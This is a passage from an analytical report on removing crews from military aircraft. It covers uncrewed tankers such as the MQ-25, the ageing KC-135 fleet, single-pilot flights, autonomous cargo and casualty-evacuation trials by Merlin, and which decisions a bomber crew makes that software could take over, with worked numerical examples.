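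Those trials are the next big hurdle. In April the Navy planned to fly the first aircraft to its test centre at Patuxent River, Maryland, later in the year, to prepare for work at sea. In late October the aircraft was still flying from Illinois, where a second airframe was about to arrive by truck for final assembly, according to *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly* (Satam, 2026). Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* reported that month that precision landings and flying in the airspace around a carrier would come next. By November, Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for the first time and considering wider roles for it, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

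A carrier landing, like automatic refuelling, depends on knowing the aircraft's position relative to a moving object. The X-47B showed that the basic method works when it landed itself on a carrier in 2013. The MQ-25 has to land this way routinely, in bad weather, on a deck full of people and crewed aircraft. The Navy expects the first production aircraft in 2029, five years after it had hoped to have the type in service.

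### Sixty thousand pounds of fuel

The MQ-25 is often said to deliver up to 16,000 pounds of fuel about 500 nautical miles from its carrier. If a strike force needed 60,000 pounds at that distance, the carrier would have to launch four MQ-25s, because three could deliver only 48,000 pounds.

To compare the alternatives, we assume that a Super Hornet acting as a tanker can give away 8,000 pounds of fuel at the same distance. We also assume that a KC-135 flying from land takes off with 200,000 pounds of fuel, burns 12,000 pounds an hour, and spends four hours flying out, one hour refuelling and four hours flying back. If it lands with 12,000 pounds in reserve, it can give away 80,000 pounds.

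| Tanker | Fuel each delivers (lb) | Launches needed | Fuel left over (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-25 | 16,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| MQ-25 that has to wait longer | 12,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Super Hornet with a refuelling pod | 8,000 | 8 | 4,000 |
| KC-135 from a land base | 80,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

*Illustrative launches needed to deliver 60,000 pounds of fuel.*

On these figures, four MQ-25s do the work of eight fighters. The strike force gains fewer than eight fighters, however, because an MQ-25 with its wings folded takes up roughly as much deck as a Super Hornet, and the extra fighters need fuel of their own.

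Suppose that the original force was ten fighters, each taking 6,000 pounds, with eight more acting as tankers. Together they fill 18 parking spaces. If the ship replaces n of these 18 aircraft with MQ-25s and sends every remaining fighter on the strike, it has enough fuel when

16,000 × n ≥ 6,000 × (18 − n)

The smallest whole number that works is five. The ship can then send 13 fighters instead of ten, using the same deck space and number of launches. The three extra fighters are a worthwhile 30 percent increase, but far fewer than eight.

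If each MQ-25 has a 90 percent chance of arriving with a working hose, and failures are independent, all four arrive only 66 percent of the time. Launching a fifth raises the chance of at least four arriving to 92 percent. A single KC-135 with the same reliability would arrive 90 percent of the time, but if it failed the strike force would get no fuel from it, whereas losing one of four MQ-25s would still leave 48,000 pounds of fuel.

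The large tanker delivers far more fuel per flight, but it needs a long runway within reach and airspace where a big, slow aircraft can survive. A small tanker makes sense for the Navy because its alternative to the MQ-25 is to refuel from fighters that it would rather use for something else. The Air Force's alternative is the KC-135, and in this example it would take five MQ-25s to replace one KC-135 flight. The Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued in *Resilient Aerial Refueling* that small tankers are inadequate for most of the Air Force's needs, partly because they cannot support the formations of fighters it is likely to send.

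### An old fleet that is short of parts

In early March 2026 the Air Force had 373 KC-135s and 103 KC-46s, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026). The KC-135 entered service in 1957. Air Force officials told GAO that newer equipment will help keep it flying until at least 2050, and possibly until 2075. The law also requires the fleet to grow to at least 502 tankers by October 2028, up from the previous minimum of 466, Diana Maurer of GAO said in a podcast (2026).

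Between fiscal years 2019 and 2025, the Air Force's tanker fleet grew by four aircraft, but its total fuel capacity fell by about 7.4 million pounds, as much as 37 KC-135s can carry. The Air Force retired 21 KC-135s and all 59 of its KC-10s, a larger tanker that could carry 356,000 pounds of fuel. It added 84 KC-46s, which carry about 212,000 pounds each.

Many of the remaining tankers are not ready to fly. Both types missed the Air Force's availability standards in each of those years. Maintainers at several units mainly blamed parts shortages. Some suppliers have stopped making parts for the KC-135, while parts of the much newer KC-46 are wearing out sooner than planners expected. The auditors also heard about inexperienced maintainers, hangars that were too small and corrosion on aircraft parked outside.

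Removing the pilots would solve none of these maintenance problems. An uncrewed KC-135 would need the same scarce parts and hangars, and its extra computers and sensors would add to the maintainers' work. GAO did not examine whether pilots were in short supply, so smaller crews could still help, but its maintenance findings make it doubtful that automation alone would put many more tankers in the air.

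The KC-135 will stay in service for a long time even if the Air Force buys every KC-46 it wants. It already plans to have 188 KC-46s and hopes to order 75 more, which would bring the total to 263. It would still need 239 other tankers to meet the minimum of 502, and those will be KC-135s unless a new design arrives.

### Choosing the next tanker

Air Force leaders have been thinking about uncrewed tankers for at least a decade. In 2016 General Carlton Everhart, then head of Air Mobility Command, suggested that the tanker of 2030 to 2035 might be a fairly small uncrewed aircraft able to enter defended airspace alongside stealth fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Trimble's *USAF Discussing Larger Fighters, Weaponized KC-46, Roper Says* reports that Will Roper, then the service's chief buyer, described a choice between a tanker larger than the KC-46 that would stay farther from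 danger and a small, stealthy, uncrewed "micro-tanker" that could work close to enemy defences or even inside them.

The growing range of enemy weapons is the reason for looking beyond today's tankers. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, warned that tankers and transports were at risk over ever greater distances, TWZ (formerly The War Zone) reported. This especially affects fighters that need fuel close to their targets. In April, Defense One (2026) reported that KC-135s in the existing fleet were already taking heavy battle damage in the Iran war.

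The programme for a replacement is the Next Generation Air-refueling System (NGAS). General Johnny Lamontagne, who led Air Mobility Command in 2025, said that "just about every option is on the table", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The possibilities include a stealthy tanker, a converted business jet, a blended-wing-body aircraft and an uncrewed tanker.

These options solve different problems. A stealthy tanker could go closer to the enemy, but it would be expensive, and fighters would have to meet it without revealing its position. A blended wing merges smoothly with the aircraft's body, which reduces drag and leaves more fuel for other aircraft, but does not by itself make a tanker hard to find. The Air Force hired JetZero in 2023 to build a demonstrator with this shape, according to TWZ's *F-47 Fighter Reveal Draws New Attention To USAF Stealth Tanker Plans*. A business jet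 would be cheaper and could use more airfields, but it would carry much less fuel. An uncrewed tanker lets commanders take greater risks, at least if it is cheap enough to lose.

A mix of aircraft may therefore make more sense than a single type. Lieutenant General Rebecca Sonkiss, acting head of Air Mobility Command, said in February 2026 that NGAS could become a family of crewed and uncrewed aircraft of different sizes. Air Data News reported that Northrop Grumman has proposed one such family: a large blended-wing tanker, a medium tanker based on Embraer's KC-390 transport with an automatic boom, and a small uncrewed refueller.

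In a family like this, a large tanker could stay far back and refill small ones that carry the fuel forward. This would compensate for the small tanker's limited capacity, but it would require an uncrewed aircraft that can receive fuel as well as deliver it. Every transfer would also add a rendezvous that could fail.

Boeing's candidate is a larger, land-based version of the MQ-25. It is intended partly to refuel collaborative combat aircraft in contested airspace, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Unveils Land-Based MQ-25 Autonomous Tanker Design*. These jets would be well suited to it because they are smaller than crewed fighters and should each need less fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in 2025 that the Air Force's interest may depend on how the Navy's programme fares. A delay to that programme could therefore hurt the land-based version too.

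Funding so far is small. In its April 2026 budget request, the Air Force moved its funding from NGAS to a new effort called Advanced Tanker Systems. It requested $13 million, compared with $11.9 million for NGAS the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force shifts sixth-gen tanker strategy*. The three MQ-25s that the Navy ordered in September cost more than 40 times as much. The new effort focuses on equipment that could go on several kinds of tanker, such as communications, electronic warfare and defensive systems.

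The Air Force is still considering a new aircraft and studying the alternatives. Working on the equipment first is reasonable while the airframe is undecided. But *AMC Head Looks to Pair B-21 With ‘Capable, Modern Tanker’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the service wanted NGAS by the mid-2030s and that time for a decision is running out. In September 2026, the service was still refining its requirements for new tankers, according to Trevithick (2026) in *USAF Assessing Feasibility Of Restarting C-17 Production*.

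Williams reported that the technology for very large uncrewed tankers is not ready either. Size alone is not the obstacle. Airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s, and the uncrewed Global Hawk has about the same wingspan as a KC-135, although it weighs only a tenth as much at take-off.

Replacing everything else a tanker crew does is harder. Boeing designed the MQ-25 for computer control from the start, whereas the KC-135's designers assumed people would work its controls and deal with its faults. A large tanker also usually has a boom, which would have to work automatically or be controlled by an operator on the ground over a fast, reliable video link. A crash near a base would also be far worse with 200,000 pounds of fuel aboard than with a small tanker's load.

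### One pilot instead of two

The Air Force has tried the less ambitious step of flying a tanker with fewer people. On 25 October 2022, a crew from the 22nd Air Refueling Wing in Kansas flew a KC-46 mission without a co-pilot. General Mike Minihan, then head of Air Mobility Command, ordered the test to check procedures for a war against a major power such as China or Russia, Defense Daily reported.

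The War Zone reported that these plans raised questions about flight safety. Two pilots can check each other's work, and if one becomes ill, the other can land. In an emergency, one can fly while the other works through a checklist. A tanker's boom operator can help in the cockpit, but not while steering the boom, when the tanker is closest to another aircraft. A successful planned mission shows that a prepared crew can manage the normal workload, but it gives little idea of how a lone pilot would cope with an emergency such as an engine fire at night.

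The Air Force argues that, in a major war, flying tankers out with one pilot each may be safer than leaving them on a base that is about to come under missile attack. Smaller crews could also let the service fly more missions. Both arguments are reasonable for an emergency but much weaker for routine flying, when there is usually time to find a second pilot.

Smaller crews allow more missions only if enough tankers are working to fly them. Suppose a wing has 60 pilots who can each fly once a day, and each working tanker can fly twice a day. The wing has enough pilots for 30 flights a day with two pilots per flight, or 60 with one. If 20 tankers are working, they can make only 40 flights, so halving the crew adds a third to the total instead of doubling it. If only 12 are working, they can make 24 flights, and a smaller crew adds none. Given the shortages of parts that GAO found, the second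 case deserves at least as much attention as the first.

Software could make reduced crews safer by taking over some of the missing pilot's work. Merlin, an American company that develops systems to fly existing aircraft, signed a research agreement with the aerospace firm Sierra Nevada and two Air Force commands to work on the KC-135. Merlin collected data on flights from MacDill Air Force Base in Florida in May 2024, and in September it hoped to demonstrate its system in flight within a year, The War Zone reported. The system would first give crews an extra margin of safety and could later lead to optionally crewed tankers.

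The target for that demonstration passed more than a year ago, and the Air Force still has no KC-135 that can do its job without people aboard. Its leaders do not seem to expect one soon. In September 2026, Major General Gerald Donohue, the deputy commander of Air Mobility Command, said, "The last KC-135 pilot has not been born" (Stassis, 2026, *Tanker fleet modernization will continue for decades, US Air Force officials say*). Someone born that month would probably not finish pilot training much before 2050.

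## Moving cargo and casualties without a crew

Cargo flights ought to be easier to automate than refuelling because a transport does not have to touch another aircraft in flight. In 2009 American planners wanted autonomy to start with large, predictable cargo deliveries. But a transport has to land and someone has to unload it, whereas a tanker pumps its fuel into the receiving aircraft. In 2024 General Van Ovost, then in charge of American military transport, asked how an aircraft could land on a road or an airstrip, unload itself and fly home.

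### From the loading ramp to the flight home

An airlift mission starts with the loadmaster, the crew member in charge of the cargo. The loadmaster decides where each pallet goes so that the aircraft balances, and checks that chains and locks will keep it there. The balance point, or centre of gravity, is the average position of all the weight aboard:

centre of gravity = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

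Here each w is a weight and each x is its distance from a fixed point, such as the nose. Suppose a loaded transport weighs 142,000 pounds and the ground crew puts a 7,000-pound pallet ten feet too far back. The centre of gravity moves back by 7,000 × 10 / 142,000, or about half a foot, which the pilots can usually correct for. A heavy load that breaks loose is far more dangerous. In 2013 an armoured vehicle slid backwards inside a 747 freighter taking off from Bagram, Afghanistan, and wrecked some of the aircraft's controls. All seven people aboard died.

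Software can do this calculation instantly, but it needs accurate weights. People still weigh the pallets, tie them down and spot frayed straps.

Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), which the company wrote for the American aviation regulator, is one of the more detailed public records of the flying itself. In June 2023 Merlin flew a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine cargo aircraft, from Fairbanks to five remote airports in Alaska, and used its software on 17 flights. A pilot taxied to the runway, switched the system on and released the brakes. The software then flew the take-off, the route and the landing, and the pilot switched it off at touchdown and taxied to parking.

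Taxiing is a solved problem at a surveyed base, where the MQ-25 has already done it. It is harder on a strip with trucks, soldiers and loose stones, because the aircraft has to recognise each obstacle and decide whether to wait or go round.

The system managed 40 of 41 take-offs in Alaska. It failed once because a navigation unit had not settled before the run began, which gave the computer the wrong heading. But Merlin (2026) described two take-offs in April 2026 as its first fully automated ones, which suggests that pilots had done some part of the job until then.

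An ordinary autopilot can follow a route for hours in the cruise, so the crew's work is mostly changing the route. After Merlin added a way to steer the Caravan off its planned path, the Alaska pilots used it an average of 14 times per flight, largely to avoid cloud. Merlin's rules at the time allowed only visual flying, so an aircraft with permission to fly through cloud would need fewer detours. On one trip, bad weather blocked the way to the planned destination and the crew diverted. They found that they lacked the fuel for the whole alternative route, and they left out one airport because they couldn't confirm that it had fuel to sell.

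The system completed 39 of 41 landings, some of them on gravel, where it performed about as well as on asphalt. Crosswinds prevented the other two. In the first, an automatic weather station had reported almost no crosswind, but ten feet above the runway the aircraft was drifting so badly that the crew took over. After landing, they judged from the windsock that the crosswind was about 15 knots. A road in a war zone may have no weather station, so the aircraft has to work out the wind from its own drift and abandon the landing early enough to climb away.

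A damaged strip also has craters and wreckage. Pilots can fly over the strip to inspect it before landing, or a ground team can walk its length. Cameras and software might do some of this inspection, but the Alaska flights all went to established airports, so they did not test it. Even at one of those airports, gravel damaged the propeller, and the team stopped flying there.

The easiest answer to Van Ovost's question about unloading is to have people and a forklift waiting, which works at a base but exposes troops at a remote strip. In a quick method called a combat offload, loadmasters release the locks that hold the pallets to rollers in the floor, the pilot drives the aircraft forward, and the pallets roll off the rear ramp. An uncrewed aircraft could do the same with powered locks and a camera to check that nobody is standing behind it. It could also drop the load by parachute without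 landing, but that is less accurate and the aircraft can't pick anything up.

Then someone has to move the supplies off the strip. In August 2026 the U.S. Army chose six companies to develop ground robots that would resupply infantry and evacuate casualties (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). Such a robot could meet an uncrewed transport, but both machines would have to use the same information about where the pallet is and how to lift it.

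During the turnaround, people refuel the aircraft, check for damaged tyres and chipped propellers, and secure any return load. An aircraft that carries fuel for both legs can skip the refuelling, but it carries less cargo. The inspection is harder to skip. After landing on stones, a crew will walk around the aircraft before taking off again. An uncrewed aircraft needs either sensors that can find the same damage or a soldier with a checklist. It must also confirm that its doors are shut, its remaining load is balanced and the runway is clear. The flight home is comparatively easy because it ends at a familiar base.

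### Fitting a computer into an existing cockpit

An air force already owns hundreds of older transports, and fitting them with a kit that flies them would be much cheaper than replacing them with new ones designed to work without a crew. The kit has to move the controls that pilots move by hand and detect what pilots see or hear.

Merlin's kit, the Merlin Pilot, uses sensors and cameras to work out where the aircraft is and where it is heading, according to Flying. On the Caravan, the computer uses a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface, to determine when to raise the nose before touchdown. Several approaches in Alaska crossed rivers, so the engineers watched for any effect of the water on the altimeter, but its readings were accurate by the time the computer needed them.

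Engineers attach servos, which are small electric motors, to move the controls. *Civil & Military Certification Programs*, a set of slides by Merlin's certification manager (Trank, 2024), lists servos for the Caravan's elevator, rudder, ailerons, elevator trim and power lever, but only position sensors for the flaps. The computer could therefore check that someone had set the flaps correctly for take-off, but apparently could not set them itself. The software also changes its gain in flight because the same movement of a control surface has a bigger effect at high speed.

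The autopilot servos on the C-130J Hercules, a four-engine transport that works from short and unpaved strips, are too weak for Merlin's autonomy software. Timothy Burns, Merlin's chief technology officer, told Aviation Week's *Merlin Labs Completes First Review Of C-130J Autonomy Software* (2026) that the software needs the same control authority as a human pilot, which the existing servos do not provide. Engineers often limit the force of autopilot servos so that a pilot can overpower one that malfunctions. A stronger servo lets the computer handle a gusty landing, but it also makes a wrong command more dangerous, so the engineers have to find another way to stop such a command.

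Talking to air traffic control is hard to automate. In the early C-130J design, software would turn a controller's speech into text and propose a change to the flight, and the aircraft would act only after the pilot agreed, a Merlin spokesperson told Airforce Technology (2024). Such software also has to pick out the calls meant for its own aircraft. In the Alaska recordings, Merlin counted 4,102 radio transmissions over 12 flights, of which only 453 were for its own aircraft.

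About half of those 453 required the pilot to do something in the air, but only 37 of them called for a new speed, height or direction. Most of the rest involved radio frequencies, pressure settings or questions. Controllers corrected themselves mid-sentence, got the aircraft type wrong, and once relayed a message through the crew of a passing airliner because the Caravan was about to fly out of radio range. One controller noticed the aircraft wandering and asked if it was encountering ice or turbulence.

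Another 28 calls needed a pilot to look outside, usually for other aircraft. Perfect speech recognition would not be enough for these, because a computer told to "follow the Skyhawk" also has to find that aircraft. In August 2026 Merlin (2026) announced that it had agreed with New Zealand's aviation regulator on what evidence would show that its speech software is safe.

The last job is dealing with surprises. Pilots may smell smoke before any warning light comes on, but software has to detect a fault through its sensors, choose a response and decide whether to continue the mission. The right response depends on the aircraft. A C-130J that loses one of its four engines can usually fly on to a runway, while a Caravan that loses its only engine has to land somewhere within gliding range.

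Pilots also do work other than flying. A commentary in Fortune (2026) divides their job into aviating, navigating, communicating and "operating", which includes sensors, fuel balance and cargo. Burns gave the example of a C-130J co-pilot who, after landing at a forward base to refuel the Army's tanks, flips switches to move fuel around the aircraft. Software could do that now, and it would save work even if two pilots stayed in the cockpit for the next twenty years.

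### A Hercules that has yet to fly itself

In June 2024, U.S. Special Operations Command, which runs America's commando forces, gave Merlin a C-130J contract worth up to $105 million over five years. Merlin's immediate aim was to reduce the work enough for one person to fly the aircraft without a co-pilot. AIN's *Merlin’s Autonomous C-130J Passes Critical Design Review* (2026) reports that fully uncrewed flight remains the company's long-term aim. The contract calls for "crew workload reduction", a phrase that Burns considered quite broad.

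In October 2024, Trank expected demonstration flights in the third quarter of 2025. By March 2026, when Merlin passed its preliminary design review, the first flight had slipped to later in 2026, and the command had withdrawn the AC-130J gunship that Merlin was going to use. The critical design review, which settles the final design before engineers start modifying an aircraft, followed in June. The command still had not picked a replacement then, because it needed its aircraft for operations.

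In November the command ordered another $8.9 million of work, according to *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* (Ryan, 2026). Merlin will adjust the flight control software, study how crews use it, and simulate equipment failures before it installs anything. It must also get cybersecurity approval and update its plan for proving the aircraft safe. The company has not given a date for the first flight. This order and an earlier one for the design reviews total $24.8 million, less than a quarter of the contract's maximum.

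It is much better to discover in a simulator than over a town that the software mishandles an engine failure, so none of this means that the programme is failing. But the programme covers only the cockpit, not the work of the C-130J's loadmaster. Even if Merlin achieves everything it has promised between take-off and touchdown, Van Ovost's aircraft will still need unloading after it lands on the road.

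### Caravans, a SkyCourier and Chinese freighters

Small aircraft are well ahead in autonomous cargo transport. *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept* (Ryan, 2026) reports that autonomous Caravans flew more than 6,600 miles on logistics missions in two U.S. Air Force exercises in 2024. They used software from Xwing, whose autonomy team then joined the air-taxi developer Joby. A demonstration in the Pacific in 2025 added more than 7,300 miles.

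At a Caravan's cruising speed of about 200 miles an hour, that distance takes roughly 70 hours to fly. This is enough flying to show that a small autonomous aircraft can fit into a military exercise and carry useful loads between ordinary airfields, but not to show how often one would crash. Mileage also doesn't measure how much help each aircraft needed on the ground.

In September 2026, Textron, which makes the Caravan, and Merlin announced the SkyCourier UX, a concept for an uncrewed version of Textron's larger, twin-engine SkyCourier. It would carry about 6,000 pounds and have room for three standard air-freight containers. One version has no cockpit and a large cargo door in the nose. The designers are also considering built-in loading machinery and landing gear that kneels to bring the floor closer to the ground. These features come closer to answering Van Ovost than anything in the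 C-130J programme, because the designers can change the aircraft as well as its controls. Without a cockpit, though, nobody could fly the aircraft by hand when its software was under repair or a government forbade uncrewed flights. The UX has no schedule yet for flight tests or production.

Seck (2026), in *Cessna Cuts Cockpit Out Of SkyCourier Cargo Hauler For Uncrewed Logistics*, contrasted the proposal with China's progress "at warp speed" in the same field. Chinese companies had aircraft flying two years before Textron's announcement. In May 2024 Phoenix Wings, part of the delivery company SF Express, began using its Fengzhou-98 drones to carry fresh fruit from the island of Hainan to Guangdong on the mainland. In June the state manufacturer AVIC first flew the HH-100, designed to carry 700 kilograms (about 1,500 pounds). In August Sichuan Tengden flew a twin-engine drone with a planned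 payload of two tonnes (about 4,400 pounds).

The fruit deliveries are an actual service, so China is ahead of a concept that exists only on paper. But they are relatively easy, because the route is fixed and there are staff at both ends. The HH-100 and the Tengden drone have smaller payloads than the UX and carry a small fraction of what a C-130J does. For now, China's lead is in light freight, which would help a military transport fleet mainly through cheaper parts and more experience.

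### Thirty-four flights or five

Delivering 200,000 pounds of supplies to a force would take five flights by a C-130J, which can carry roughly 42,000 pounds. Aircraft with the UX's planned payload of 6,000 pounds would need 34 flights, or 40 if each had to replace 1,000 pounds of cargo with extra fuel for the flight home.

On a safe route to a good runway, the five large flights are clearly the better choice. On a dangerous route, the choice depends on what the commander most fears losing. In the table below, every flight has the same chance of being shot down before it delivers, losses are independent, each C-130J carries an equal share of the load, and all three crew members die if their aircraft is shot down.

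| | 34 small uncrewed flights | Five C-130J flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average aircraft lost, 1% risk per flight | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Average aircraft lost, 5% risk per flight | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| Average crew members lost, 5% risk | 0 | 0.75 |
| Chance of losing at least a fifth of the supplies, 5% risk | 0.1% | 23% |

*Illustrative losses in delivering 200,000 pounds.*

The small aircraft lose 6.8 times as many airframes, so they save money on airframes only if each costs less than about a seventh of the price of a C-130J. Whatever their price, they save lives, and they make delivery more predictable than with C-130Js because each loss destroys 3 percent of the supplies instead of 20 percent.

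Real losses would not be independent, because a missile battery under the route could shoot down one aircraft after another. This is another argument for small loads. A commander who loses the first two of 34 flights can send the rest a different way, while one who loses the first two of five has already lost 40 percent. But 34 flights also give the enemy more chances to notice the route.

Limited runway space can reverse the answer. Suppose a strip has room for one aircraft at a time, and a small aircraft takes 30 minutes to land, unload and leave, while a C-130J takes 45. The small aircraft then need 17 hours to deliver the cargo, and the C-130Js need less than four. If soft ground limits each C-130J to half its load, or 20,000 pounds, the C-130Js need ten flights instead of five but still finish in seven and a half hours. The small aircraft can catch up only if they can use several strips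 at once. With four strips, the busiest handles nine flights and finishes in four and a half hours.

The C-130J sometimes cannot land where a SkyCourier can, more because of its weight than the runway length it needs. It handles short strips well, so the SkyCourier's advantage there is smaller than the difference in size suggests. But a fully loaded C-130J weighs about eight times as much as a SkyCourier, and a patched crater or country road that supports the SkyCourier may collapse under the C-130J.

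Aircraft that take off vertically don't need a runway, but they usually carry less or fly shorter distances. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* records more than 700 hours of autonomous flight by an optionally crewed Black Hawk helicopter up to August 2025. Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomy software to be integrated into uncrewed logistics aircraft* reports that Lockheed's subsidiary Sikorsky said in July 2026 that it would put the same software into the MV250, a hybrid vertical take-off aircraft for uncrewed deliveries.

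As with tankers, a mix of types would probably work best. Crewed C-130Js could take the 200,000 pounds to a base outside the range of most enemy weapons, and small uncrewed aircraft could carry it the rest of the way. Only the short, dangerous last leg would be without loadmasters. The drawback is that the cargo would have to be loaded and unloaded a second time, which requires people and equipment at the intermediate base.

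### Carrying the wounded

Evacuating casualties is a different problem from moving cargo, even with the same aircraft, because a hard landing or a three-hour delay that supplies can withstand could harm a wounded soldier.

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan tried to get casualties to advanced care within the "golden hour" after an injury. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military trying to shed ‘paper-based’ triage systems* (2026) reported that some officials now call that a luxury they would have to give up in a large-scale war. In much of Africa, distance also delays care. Hospitals are few, and a commander may hesitate to send a helicopter crew hundreds of miles into danger for one patient.

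U.S. Africa Command has given Merlin $500,000 to test autonomous casualty evacuation in Morocco. *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a Caravan will take off on its own, fly to a remote collection point, wait while people simulate loading a patient, then fly back and land. The command plans the test for early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Merlin says the aircraft can do this without continuous control from the ground and can keep to its authorised route if communications fail.

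The Caravan will carry oxygen, electrical power and mounts for patient monitors, and its wide door and flat floor should let medics load a stretcher without special equipment. This covers the patient's basic needs only if somebody can use the onboard equipment. A bandage can slip, a breathing tube can block and a sedated patient can wake up, and each of these requires hands-on care. Software can help detect such problems, but someone must be in the cabin to respond to an alarm. *Rescue Reimagined* (Hepburn, 2026) describes $999,000 in prizes that the U.S. Army and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered in February 2026 for portable tools that guide treatment and predict when a patient is about to get worse, including tools for users without medical training.

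Even the route becomes a medical decision. The Caravan's cabin is unpressurised, so the patient breathes thinner air as it climbs. Gas trapped in the body also expands as the pressure outside falls:

V₂ / V₁ = P₁ / P₂

Air pressure at 10,000 feet is about 69 percent of its sea-level value, so air trapped around an injured lung would take up about 45 percent more space if it were free to expand. At 5,000 feet it would take up about 20 percent more. In Alaska, Merlin's crews sometimes climbed above 12,500 feet to get over cloud. Climbing that high could kill a patient with certain chest wounds, so the flight software needs a height limit from the medic as well as a destination. It also needs data on which nearer airfields have a surgeon, in case the patient gets worse on the way.

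Sending a medic solves several of these problems but again risks a healthy person's life, which the uncrewed aircraft was supposed to avoid. It still keeps one or two pilots out of danger. Merlin has suggested a later version using the King Air, a larger twin-engine aircraft that would have room for several patients and medical staff.

Whether an uncrewed flight is worth the risk depends heavily on the patient. Let w be the chance of surviving a wait for a crewed aircraft, a the chance of surviving if the uncrewed aircraft arrives safely, and c the chance of a fatal crash. Leaving now is the better choice when (1 − c) × a is greater than w, or

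c < 1 − w/a

If a badly wounded soldier has a 60 percent chance of surviving the wait and an 80 percent chance of surviving after a safe flight, the uncrewed aircraft is the better choice unless it crashes on more than a quarter of flights. For someone with a broken leg, whose chances are 98 and 99 percent, the highest acceptable crash rate is about 1 percent. The estimated chance of survival after a safe flight has to account for the harm from flying without a medic, which nobody can estimate reliably until such flights take place.

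These numbers don't determine who may accept the risk. A conscious patient can accept it if a medic explains it honestly and waiting is a real option, but many of the people who would gain most are unconscious. Armed forces could ask soldiers for consent before they deploy, much as hospitals record patients' wishes in advance, but soldiers may find it hard to refuse if a commander wants them to sign. Africa Command is also considering the system for civilians, who would not have given consent in advance.

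For an unconscious patient, the choice would fall to the medic at the collection point, who already decides who flies first and who can wait. The medic would need a crash rate to make the comparison, but one cannot be estimated from the Morocco test, which involved a simulated patient and a handful of flights at most. Until there is a credible figure, the strongest case for uncrewed evacuation is a patient who will almost certainly die without it.

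## Taking the crew out of a long-range bomber

For most of a long-range strike, a bomber flies much as a transport does, so software that could fly a transport across an ocean could probably do the same with a bomber. The rest of the crew's work is a handful of decisions about the strike order, the enemy's defences and the target, and machines already make some of these decisions.

### From the order to the release

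A strike begins with an order that names targets, weapons and times. The crew check that the order is genuine and that they have the fuel and weapons to carry it out. Computers do both checks well. A crew may also notice that an order makes no sense, perhaps because the coordinates fall on a friendly position. Software can catch that mistake if it has an up-to-date map of friendly forces, but mistakes that nobody anticipated are harder for it to catch.

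Planners then choose a route past the enemy's radars and missiles. Suppose they divide the map into small squares and estimate, for each one, the chance per minute that the enemy will shoot the bomber down. If λ is that risk and t is the number of minutes the bomber spends in a square, then

P(survival) = exp(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …))

To find the safest route, the computer adds up the risk in each minute of flight and picks the route with the smallest total, much as a car's navigation system minimizes driving time. A direct route that spends six minutes near a missile battery, at a risk of 2 percent a minute, gives an 89 percent chance of survival. A detour that spends 40 minutes at a risk of 0.05 percent a minute gives 98 percent. A stealthy bomber's risk also depends on which side it shows to each radar, so the software has to consider headings as well as positions.

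Computers have helped with this planning for decades, but their results depend on the accuracy of the map and don't account for air-defence batteries the enemy has hidden.

When a hidden radar switches on, the crew have to decide whether to go round it, jam it, attack it or carry on. A computer can find a new route in seconds, but someone still has to judge whether the enemy has detected the bomber. Turning away may expose a less stealthy side to the radar and make the bomber late to meet other aircraft. It isn't publicly known how much of this the newest bombers automate.

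Confirming a fixed target such as a bridge mostly requires checking the bomber's own position and comparing a radar picture with a stored one, which software does well. A mobile missile launcher is harder to confirm because it may have driven off and a similar truck may be parked in its place. Even a correctly identified building may no longer be a legitimate target if civilians have moved in since the planners chose it.

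Engineers automated bomb release first. In the Second World War, the American Norden bombsight could steer the aircraft through the autopilot on the final run and drop the bombs at the moment it calculated. The bombardier picked the target and kept the sight on it. Computers still calculate the timing, but people decide whether to release the bombs.

Commanders can recall a bomber until it drops its weapons. Software can easily turn the aircraft round, but the recall has to reach it first, which is hard to guarantee when the enemy is jamming its radio.

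### What a cruise missile already does

A cruise missile is a small uncrewed jet that flies once. People choose its target and usually its route, and after launch it flies itself. The early Tomahawk, an American missile that entered service in the 1980s, found its position by measuring the height of the ground beneath it and comparing the measurements with a stored map. For each possible position k, it could calculate the average mismatch:

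D(k) = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |mₙ − hₙ|) / n

Each m is a measured height, and each h is the height on the map for that position. Suppose the missile measures 120, 150, 210 and 180 metres. One strip of the map has heights of 118, 153, 207 and 181 metres, giving an average mismatch of just over 2 metres. Another has heights of 140, 160, 190 and 200 metres, giving an average mismatch of 17.5 metres. The missile is almost certainly over the first strip, so it corrects its course to match. Near the target, a camera compared the scene below with stored pictures in much the same way. Later versions added satellite navigation and a radio link through which controllers can redirect them to another target.

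Armed forces have therefore trusted machines to fly the last and most dangerous part of a strike for about forty years. The missile has very little discretion, though. A reusable uncrewed bomber would need more:

| Decision | Typical cruise missile | Reusable uncrewed bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the order | People settle it before launch | People settle it before take-off, but may send new orders for hours afterwards |
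| Routing | Follows a stored route to one target | Needs a route to many targets and another one home |
| Replanning | Little or none | Has to respond to new threats or risk losing the aircraft |
| Confirming the target | Matches its position and the scene | Can do the same for fixed targets, but has to search for mobile ones |
| Releasing or withholding | People decide when they launch it | Someone or something decides for each weapon |
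| Recall | Often impossible, though some types accept a new target | Possible until each release, if the message arrives |

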